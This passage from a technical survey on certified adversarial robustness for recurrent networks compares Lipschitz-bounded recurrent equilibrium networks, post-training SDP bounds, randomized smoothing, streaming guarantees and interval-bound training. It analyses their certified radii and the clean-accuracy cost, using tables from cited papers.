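Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries at all steps. If an attacker changes each of 16 frames by 0.05 in this norm, the total change is √(16 × 0.05²) = 0.2. With γ = 2, the outputs can change by at most 0.4. A margin is the difference between two scores, so it can fall by at most √2 × 0.4, or about 0.57. The predicted label cannot change if its margin over every other label is larger than that.

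In the three-frame example from the first section, the final state is 0.64x₁ + 0.8x₂ + x₃. Its smallest Lipschitz bound is √(0.64² + 0.8² + 1²) = 1.43, so the label is safe against any total change below 0.2/1.43 = 0.14. Adding earlier frames raises the bound only slightly, to at most 1/√(1 − 0.8²) = 1.67, because each step multiplies the effect of an earlier change by 0.8.

The same argument works for a plain tanh network if its recurrent matrix multiplies the length of any vector by at most s, with s below 1. Like the disks in the section on intervals, this bound avoids the wrapping effect. But the condition on the matrix is stricter than necessary, because the effect of old changes can fade over many steps even if a single step lengthens some vectors.

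### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, introduced a more flexible class of models with a built-in bound. At each step, such a network (a REN) computes

wₜ = φ(Dwₜ + Chₜ + Gxₜ + b)

hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + B₁wₜ + B₂xₜ + b′

where φ is a function such as tanh or ReLU, whose slope stays between 0 and 1. The output is a linear function of hₜ, wₜ and xₜ. The vector wₜ appears on both sides of the first equation, so the network has to solve for it, which is the "equilibrium" in the name. In the simpler acyclic version, each entry of wₜ depends only on earlier entries, so the network can compute them in order. There are no gates multiplying one changing quantity by another.

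Every REN is contracting, which means that two copies with different initial states but the same inputs converge exponentially:

‖hₜ − h′ₜ‖ ≤ Kαᵗ‖h₀ − h′₀‖, with α below 1.

This holds if a certain matrix built from the weights is positive definite. Earlier methods had to enforce such a condition at every training step, which limited them to fairly small networks. Revay and colleagues instead train a matrix X without constraints and compute the network's weights from it. The condition always holds because, for any X, XᵀX plus a small positive amount on the diagonal is positive definite.

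For a single-number state and no φ, the construction is easy to follow. Let XᵀX, with the small addition, have diagonal entries p and r and off-diagonal entry q. The carry-over factor is then

a = 2q/(p + r).

Positive definiteness means that q² < pr, and √(pr) is at most (p + r)/2, so a lies between −1 and 1. For example, if X has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), then p = 1, q = 2, r = 5 and a is about 0.67. Revay and colleagues add terms to the matrix to impose a chosen Lipschitz bound as well. Ordinary gradient descent can then change the free parameters in any way without breaking the guarantee.

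One of their experiments used vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet. A shaker on the wing shook the aircraft, and the models predicted the readings of three accelerometers. The table shows results for acyclic RENs, apparently from this experiment. The error is the size of the prediction error relative to the size of the measured signal. The sensitivity is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a gradient search found.

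| Lipschitz bound imposed | Largest sensitivity found | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |

Reducing the sensitivity roughly tenfold nearly doubled the error, and most of that increase came from bounds below 40. The strictest bound, 10, is nearly exact, since the true sensitivity is at least 8.8. RENs typically had about a tenth of the sensitivity of a plain recurrent network with a similar number of parameters, and with a loose bound they predicted slightly better than an LSTM. But these models predict numbers rather than classes, so the experiment gives no certified accuracy, and a bound of 10 still allows a total input change of 0.2 to move the outputs by up to 2.

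### Checking the sensitivity of a trained network

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) presents RNN-SDP, a method that bounds the sensitivity of plain tanh networks only after they have been trained. It treats each time step as a layer and compares two runs of the network. Because the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, the differences in each unit's input and output between the runs must satisfy a quadratic inequality. A solver then finds the smallest Lipschitz bound provable from a weighted combination of these inequalities.

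Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested the method on 100 networks that predict water levels in a simulated three-tank system. During training, a separate penalty kept the recurrent matrix from lengthening any vector, ensuring that a finite bound exists for all sequence lengths. The proved bound was less than 1% above the largest sensitivity that a gradient search found for a single step, and about 30% above it for long sequences of up to 100 steps. Testing ten million random pairs of inputs gave much lower estimates than the gradient search, especially for long sequences, so random testing can make a network look safer than it is.

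RNN-SDP also covers errors in the initial state, unlike the Lipschitz bound for RENs. This matters for controllers that restart their model often, but not for the text classifiers in earlier sections, whose initial state is always zero.

### Noise and a majority vote

Randomized smoothing can use any classifier. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the sequence, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original sequence only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the share of copies that get each label by much.

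A 2019 theorem by Cohen and colleagues, which Kumar, Sadasiyan and Feizi (2023) restate in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, makes this precise. If the winning class has probability p before the attack, then after a change of Euclidean size r its probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, so the label stays the same, for any change smaller than

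σΦ⁻¹(p).

The exact probability is unknown, so p is a lower confidence bound computed from the votes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 for the whole sequence. Within this radius, an attacker can change a single frame by up to 0.64, or each of 100 frames by up to 0.64/√100 = 0.064.

If the winning class has a small majority but its rivals are far behind, a more general formula helps. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives it as

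(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is a lower bound for the winner and p₂ an upper bound for the runner-up. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.38, compared with 0.13 from the simpler formula.

A classifier with ordinary training usually performs poorly on noisy inputs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the standard remedy, adding the same kind of noise to the training data. Training still uses the ordinary loss, with no interval bounds. The noise can be far larger than the changes it protects against. For 100 frames of 50 numbers each, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical total size of about 35, or 55 times the radius of 0.64.

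The guarantee applies to the vote, so a deployed system must run the network many times for each prediction. Li and colleagues call such verification probabilistic because it can wrongly certify an unsafe input, with a probability no greater than a small chosen value such as 0.1%. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies receive the same label, p can be at most 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which caps the radius at about 2.46σ.

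*AdaptDel*, from the previous section, applies the same idea to text edits.

### Smoothing on time series

In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested smoothing on several kinds of network, including one that combines an LSTM with convolutional layers. The table shows this network's results on CricketX, a set of motion recordings in 12 classes, with 300 readings per recording. They used 1,000 noisy copies of each recording and a different formula for the radius. The last column is the average radius divided by √300.

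| Noise σ | Accuracy | Average certified radius | Same radius spread over all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.8% | 0.237 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 73.8% | 0.441 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 72.6% | 0.798 | 0.046 |
| 0.8 | 68.5% | 1.360 | 0.079 |
| 1.6 | 65.6% | 1.722 | 0.099 |

Robustness increased with almost no loss of accuracy up to σ = 0.4. However, the averages apparently include the radii of misclassified recordings, so they don't measure how robust the correct predictions are.

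A classifier can also have a large average radius and still be useless. On a set of chlorine measurements with three classes, the same network had an average radius of 3.300 at σ = 1.6, but its accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.3%. The two other kinds of network also scored between 54% and 55%. Perhaps all of them gave nearly every recording the same label, which no attack can change.

Combining five separately trained networks raised the LSTM-based network's average radius on CricketX from 1.722 to 1.928 at the highest noise level, and accuracy from 65.6% to 66.2%. Dong and colleagues also proposed training only one network and averaging its outputs over several versions of each recording with some readings set to zero. This often helped the other networks, but it lowered the LSTM-based network's accuracy on CricketX at every noise level, which they attribute to sequential models being sensitive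 to missing values.

### Streams and sliding windows

A speech detector or an activity monitor may have to make predictions indefinitely, with no time to classify thousands of noisy copies. Kumar and colleagues use a single noisy copy per prediction and guarantee the average performance over the whole stream. Each prediction may depend only on the last w inputs. If the attacker's changes have an average Euclidean size of at most ε per input, the expected performance falls by at most

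wψ(ε), with ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

The function ψ measures how much the noise distributions around the original and altered inputs differ. Changing one input can lower the expected performance of any prediction that uses it by at most ψ of the change's size. Each input affects at most w predictions, so the bound includes a factor of w. Changing some inputs more than others can't exceed the bound, because ψ grows more slowly as changes get larger. The same formula holds if the attacker can alter an input differently in each window that contains it, with ε as the average over all those alterations.

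The formula depends on the size of the window but not on the length of the stream. With σ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, ψ is about 0.10, so a window of two inputs limits the loss to 20 percentage points. A window of ten allows a loss of 99 points, which makes the guarantee practically useless. A recurrent network that carries its state from the start of the stream has no fixed window. Kumar and colleagues note that existing guarantees for models that use the whole history weaken as it grows and eventually become meaningless.

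The experiments used windows of two inputs on spoken digits and human activity recordings. In both cases, attacks never pushed the noisy models' performance below the guaranteed level. The networks were convolutional, though the proof would also cover a recurrent network that restarts for each window. Since the guarantee concerns an average, it doesn't show that any particular prediction is safe.

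### Changes in timing

Shifting a recording by one step can produce a large Euclidean change even though the signal looks the same. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures changes by dynamic time warping, a distance that first stretches or compresses parts of one series to match the other. The method adds noise to 1,000 copies of a 50-step window, takes the median of an anomaly detector's scores, and proves a Euclidean radius for the resulting decision. It then uses a known lower bound on the warping distance to convert that radius into one measured in warping distance. The method works with existing detectors without retraining.

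The conversion from a Euclidean radius to a warping radius appears to contain an error. The proof uses a lower limit on the warping distance that counts only how far the altered series lies outside an envelope around the original. For the two-step series (0, 1), the envelope runs from 0 to 1 at both steps. If the Euclidean radius is 2, the printed formula gives a warping radius of 0.73. But the series (1.42, −0.42) is just outside the Euclidean ball and only 0.59 outside the envelope, so the proof supports a radius of at most about 0.59. The certificates could still be correct, because the true warping distance may be larger than the lower limit, but the proof doesn't establish them.

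### How these guarantees compare with interval bounds

| Method | Measure of change | Kind of guarantee | Cost at use | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Largest change to any coordinate | Certain | One pass; about two more for a proof | Intervals can widen at every step |
| REN with a Lipschitz bound | Total Euclidean size | Certain | One pass | Bound stays fixed; allowance per frame shrinks with √n |
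| Majority vote over noisy copies | Total Euclidean size | Holds with a chosen confidence | 1,000 passes in the time-series tests, up to about a million elsewhere | Allowance per frame shrinks with √n for a given p and σ |
| Sliding window with noise | Average Euclidean size per input | Limits the expected loss in average performance | One pass | Independent of stream length, weaker for larger windows |

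None of these papers compares its method with interval-based training on the same recurrent network, and their radii are hard to compare because they measure change differently. A Euclidean guarantee must cover an attacker who concentrates the whole change on the most sensitive frames, so it is weak against small changes spread over every frame. If 97 zeros are added in front of the three-frame example, interval bounds prove the label safe when every frame changes by up to 0.04. The Lipschitz bound of 1.67 proves it safe for a Euclidean change of up to 0.12, which is only 0.012 per frame when spread evenly over the 100 frames.

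But when interval bounds suffer from wrapping, Lipschitz bounds are tighter. After 20 steps of the rotating example from the section on intervals, a Lipschitz bound limits the change to 6.0ε, compared with 93.34ε for the interval bound.

Smoothing has particular trouble when every coordinate can change. Suppose a text has 100 words, each represented by 50 numbers, and every number can change by up to 0.03, the radius in Zhang and colleagues' tests on reviews. The total Euclidean change can then reach 2.12. With σ = 0.5, certifying this means showing that p is at least 0.99999. Doing so at 99.9% confidence requires more than 600,000 noisy copies that all receive the same label.

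## What the guarantee costs in clean accuracy

Most inputs to a deployed classifier are unaltered, so a guarantee that lowers clean accuracy causes more errors even if no one attacks the classifier. In small recurrent text classifiers, the loss in clean accuracy has ranged from nothing to about eight percentage points. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, but some probably comes from loose bounds and imperfect training.

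### The measured loss

The table shows the clean accuracies, in percent, that Zhang and colleagues report for their twelve networks. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between ordinary training and RNN-Guard.

| Network | Ordinary | PGD | RNN-Guard | Loss with RNN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, plain, 32 units | 75.00 | 73.41 | 67.58 | 7.42 |
| Film reviews, plain, 64 | 74.95 | 75.28 | 67.62 | 7.33 |
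| Film reviews, LSTM, 32 | 75.24 | 75.95 | 73.94 | 1.30 |
| Film reviews, LSTM, 64 | 75.28 | 76.09 | 73.94 | 1.34 |
| Film reviews, GRU, 32 | 75.46 | 75.67 | 73.72 | 1.74 |
| Film reviews, GRU, 64 | 75.58 | 76.03 | 74.71 | 0.87 |
| Toxic comments, plain, 32 | 88.24 | 88.28 | 87.07 | 1.17 |
| Toxic comments, plain, 64 | 88.78 | 89.10 | 88.78 | 0.00 |
| Yelp, LSTM, 32 | 79.83 | 76.36 | 72.39 | 7.44 |
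| Yelp, LSTM, 64 | 80.00 | 78.53 | 73.16 | 6.84 |
| Yelp, GRU, 32 | 79.13 | 75.80 | 71.34 | 7.79 |
| Yelp, GRU, 64 | 79.60 | 77.75 | 73.14 | 6.46 |

On film reviews, the plain networks lose over seven points and the gated ones less than two. With 4,800 test reviews, chance alone typically moves an accuracy of 75% by about 0.6 points, so the gated networks' losses are barely measurable. This comparison doesn't show that the gates are responsible for the difference, because the plain networks also use longer word vectors, which give the attacker six times as many numbers to change.

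The loss in accuracy also depends on the task. The plain networks for toxic comments lost almost no accuracy, even though they had the same long vectors and a larger radius, perhaps because a few strong words usually determine whether a comment is toxic. On Yelp, even the gated networks lost 6.5 to 7.8 points, possibly because the reviews are longer and give the attacker more frames to alter.

Zhang and colleagues consider these losses acceptable because certified and adversarial training have lowered the clean accuracy of image classifiers by 10 to 13 points. Those results are for other tasks and other radii, so the comparison doesn't show much. The clean accuracies don't depend on the disputed proofs in this paper, but the amount of robustness gained in exchange for the lost accuracy does.

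Jia and colleagues found that certified training against word substitutions lowered a convolutional network's clean accuracy on film reviews from 89% to 81%. In deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the clean accuracy of a model that ignores word order fell from 83% to 79%. They don't report clean accuracy for their LSTM.

They also varied the mixing weight κ from 0.01 to 1.0 for the convolutional network and compared the results with data augmentation using 1 to 64 altered copies of each review. They measured robustness as accuracy under the genetic attack on 1,000 development reviews. Certified training lost some clean accuracy but reached high robustness, which data augmentation did not reach at any setting.

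The main film-review networks used κ = 0.8, and training stopped when certified accuracy on the development reviews was highest. Both choices favor the guarantee, so 81% is probably not the best clean accuracy the method can reach.

### Three possible causes

It helps to imagine four networks of the same design. A_best is the clean accuracy of the most accurate one, and A_robust is that of the most accurate one that is truly robust. A_bound belongs to the network with the lowest possible certified loss, and A_found to the network that training actually produces. Then

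total loss = (A_best − A_robust) + (A_robust − A_bound) + (A_bound − A_found).

These differences measure, in order, how much clean accuracy is lost because the robust task conflicts with the clean one, because the bounds are loose, and because training is imperfect. Nobody can compute A_robust or A_bound for a real network, but experiments give some hints.

**Conflict between the tasks.** Suppose the first frame of a sequence is 1 or −1 and matches the label 80% of the time. Each of the next 100 frames averages 0.05 if the label is positive and −0.05 if it is negative, with noise of standard deviation 0.25. One of these later frames predicts the label poorly, but the sum of all 100 matches the label's sign 97.7% of the time.

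An attacker who can change every frame by 0.05 can move both averages to zero, after which these 100 frames carry no information about the label. No classifier can then be right more than 80% of the time. Full robustness therefore lowers accuracy by about 18 points, no matter how tight the bounds or how good the training. An attacker who can alter only one frame moves the sum by 0.05. The sum's average size is 5, so robustness to that attacker barely lowers accuracy.

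PGD training gives a rough idea of how much robustness conflicts with clean accuracy. It trains for robustness without using bounds, so any accuracy lost should come from the conflict rather than from loose bounds. On film reviews and toxic comments, it lowered clean accuracy for only one of eight networks. On Yelp, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 3.5 points, between a fifth and a half of the drop with RNN-Guard. This suggests that the conflict is fairly small at these radii. But PGD-trained networks may be much less robust than they look, in which case these losses understate the conflict.

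**Some harmless weights are hard to bound.** The main results in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) concern networks made of linear layers. IBP's bounds for these networks are loose because they ignore effects that cancel between layers, as with the linear recurrence in the section on intervals. For two layers, the bounds are exact only if, for each input and output, all the routes between them have the same sign. This is a severe restriction, because when no weights are zero and the product of the layers is a d × d matrix, one can choose at most 2d − 1 of its d² signs freely. With d = 64, that is 127 of 4,096 signs.

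Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true radius divided by IBP's radius. At random starting weights, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. IBP training raises it, almost to 1 in some networks, and clean accuracy falls. Training methods that don't use IBP barely raise tightness, and they produce more accurate but less robust networks. The certified loss therefore penalises effects that cancel each other, even though this cancellation doesn't make the network less robust.

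These results are for layered networks, but an unrolled linear recurrence is a layered network with the same matrix at every step. The input and output weights each act once between a frame and the class scores, while the recurrent matrix acts once for every later frame. For a frame 100 steps back, the looseness of its bound therefore enters 100 times. As a result, the certified loss constrains the recurrent weights, which carry memory, the most.

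The rotating recurrence from the section on intervals, whose box grows although its true state shrinks, shows how this can waste accuracy. To stop the box from growing without changing the rotation, training would have to lower the factor that scales the state at each step from 0.849 to 0.707. After 20 steps, the state would then retain 0.1% of a frame's effect instead of 3.7%. The original weights were harmless because they already limited an attacker's true effect on the state.

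A linear recurrence escapes the penalty entirely only if each unit copies one unit's previous value, possibly with its sign flipped. To keep a box with equal sides from growing, the absolute weights in each row must sum to at most 1. A row's Euclidean length is at most that sum, and a matrix's determinant is at most the product of its rows' lengths, so the determinant is at most 1 in size. A recurrence that forgets nothing needs a determinant of at least 1 in size, which is possible only if every row contains a single 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere.

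A network can therefore remember under certified training, but only if it stores numbers without mixing them. An LSTM's memory cell can do this because the forget gate scales each stored number separately, although the gates still depend on the old state through full matrices.

Tight boxes aren't always necessary, however. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, found that for small radii, the image networks with higher certified accuracy consistently had lower tightness, and the best had a tightness close to zero. For larger radii, lowering tightness carelessly could reduce certified accuracy. Recurrent networks may need tighter boxes than these image networks did, because the benchmark used a far more precise verifier than any that handles long texts in an LSTM.

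Certified training can fail to find weights that fit even the training data well. Jia and colleagues' convolutional network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly after certified training, while ordinary training gave 89% accuracy on unseen reviews. Making the certified network deeper or wider did not help.

The substitutions can explain very little of this shortfall. Two reviews with different labels can share an altered version only if they have the same number of words and their lists of substitutes overlap at every position, which must be extremely rare. Some classifier could therefore label nearly every version of every training review correctly. The shortfall must come mainly from loose bounds, the limits of this kind of network, or the training process, including the early stopping. Jia and colleagues also suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

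The LSTM in the word-matching task gives clearer evidence of failed training, because good weights existed but training reached them only after a period with the ordinary loss.

### Why one setting per method misleads

A certified training method can produce different networks depending on κ, the training radius, the schedule and other settings. Suppose one method gives 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy, and another gives 76% and 63%. Neither is better on both measures, and different settings could reverse both differences, so it is more useful to compare the methods' Pareto fronts.

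Kaulen and colleagues searched for such fronts for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. They varied all the settings together, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the penalties, the training radius and the strength of the attack. They used statistical models to predict the clean and certified accuracy of untried settings, then chose for the next trial the settings expected to add the most to the region the front covers. They ran 100 trials from each of three random starting points.

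To save time, the search estimates certified accuracy with fast verifiers. A slower verifier then checks a selection of the best networks, taking up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows results in percent for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, where each color value can change by up to 2/255 of its range. Each retuned result is one point from a front.

| Method | Earlier clean | Earlier certified | Retuned clean | Retuned certified |
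|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 | 52.85 | 71.40 | 55.54 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 53.97 | 76.78 | 59.86 |
| SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 | 81.96 | 64.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 | 79.95 | 63.99 |

MTL-IBP beats SABR on both clean and certified accuracy in the earlier results, and the order reverses in the retuned results. But another point on MTL-IBP's front has the highest certified accuracy of all, 64.54%, with 79.87% clean accuracy, so a comparison of single points could favor either method.

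CROWN-IBP's earlier result came from a different network, so better settings account for only part of its gain. *CTBENCH*, a fairer comparison, tuned only for certified accuracy and found a CROWN-IBP network with 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy. The choice of settings, not the guarantee, therefore caused a loss of almost nine points in clean accuracy.

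Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR tends to do better when clean accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does. On the photographs, MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is only 0.10 points above SABR's, while repeated training runs with the same settings varied by up to 0.5 points. The difference is clearer on a harder dataset with 200 classes and a radius of 1/255, where SABR reaches 42.10% clean and 27.42% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP reaches 39.75% and 30.67%.

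For changes of 8/255, the certified accuracies that Kaulen and colleagues list all lie between 33.8% and 35.4%, so newer methods have gained little at this radius. They write that plain IBP and CROWN-IBP do best at high clean accuracy, but the individual results they list don't show this. SABR has the highest clean accuracy (56.06%, with 34.26% certified), and IBP has the highest certified accuracy (35.35%, with 50.98% clean).

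All these figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, as earlier papers had done. When they chose settings on separate images, the fronts were worse in every case at 2/255 and almost every case at 8/255.

The analysis also found that IBP gave better combinations of clean and certified accuracy when training kept more weight on the clean loss, and for longer, than in earlier work. Tuning only the mixing weight α can miss some of the better networks. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the full search found some that were better than those from trying 20 values of α with expert settings for everything else.

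This evidence comes only from image networks. Zhang and colleagues trained each recurrent network at one radius and do not state the mixing weight, so a lower weight might have recovered much of the accuracy lost on Yelp. The nearest equivalent for text is the κ sweep by Jia and colleagues, which used a convolutional network, varied only one setting and did not measure certified accuracy.

Computing a front for a recurrent model looks manageable with plain IBP. Based on the training times in earlier sections, 300 trials of 50 passes each would take three to seven days on one graphics card for a 32-unit LSTM trained on film reviews. With RNN-Guard's much slower bounds, the same trials would take about 20 months.

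### Whether intervals force the cost

If every network that IBP can certify were inaccurate, no amount of tuning would help. Theory rules this out. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend a theorem that Baader and colleagues had proved for ReLU networks. For any continuous function f on a bounded region, and any error δ > 0, there is a network N such that for every box B in the region,

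the ends of IBP's interval for N on B are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on B.

The theorem covers most common activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Multiplying a sigmoid's input by a large number makes the sigmoid close to a step function. The difference between two steps picks out an interval of inputs, and a sum of many such pieces approximates f while keeping the interval bounds tight. If an accurate and robust classifier exists, then IBP can certify some network that makes the same predictions.

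*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for the rounded arithmetic that computers use, where the match is exact, with no δ. The paper motivates the question by comparing accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is over 99% for ordinary networks and less than 63% for provably robust ones. The second figure is presumably certified accuracy, so the comparison overstates the loss in clean accuracy. The best certified networks already had clean accuracy of around 80%.

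These theorems don't establish anything about small networks. The known constructions grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, splitting each of the 1,000 numbers that represent a 20-word review into two ranges gives about 10³⁰¹ cells. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient general construction exists, even when it starts from a robust network.

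Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit on IBP that appears to contradict the previous result. Take three points on a line, with a negative label at −2, a positive label at 0 and a negative label at 2. A classifier can keep each label correct within any radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighboring points. But there is no ReLU network for which IBP can prove this at every such radius.

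A small example shows why both results are true. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, gives the right label everywhere within r of x = 0 for any radius r below 1. IBP treats both ReLU terms as if they could equal r at once, so its lower bound is 1 − 2r, and it can certify x = 0 only for radii below 0.5.

Another network, 1 − 2s(x) − 2s(−x), uses a function s(v) that is 0 up to v = 0.9, rises linearly to 1 at v = 1.1, and stays there. ReLUs can represent s exactly. This network is also right at every radius below 1, but IBP certifies all three points for every radius below 0.95. A ramp ten times as steep raises this limit to 0.995. IBP can certify some network at any chosen radius below 1, but it can't certify a single network at all of them, because the true margin falls to zero as the radius approaches 1 and even a very small error in the bounds eventually exceeds it.

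Mirman and colleagues say their theorem helps explain the poor accuracy of certified networks. It seems to explain little of the loss in practice, where the radius is usually far smaller than half the distance between inputs with different labels. Their other theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer. If points with alternating labels are 2 apart, no such network lets IBP certify 9 of them at a radius of 0.5, or 25 at a radius of 0.1. Ordinary robustness is still possible in these cases, so the limitation comes from using intervals, and adding layers removes it.

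Wang and colleagues define networks in a way that excludes recurrent ones. Their result should still extend to recurrent networks in principle, for sequences up to a fixed length. A recurrent network with a large state could copy each frame into its own slot, which box bounds track exactly, and a deep enough cell could then apply their network to all the slots. A 32-unit LSTM is too small for this construction, so its limited size could still force it to give up accuracy for a guarantee.
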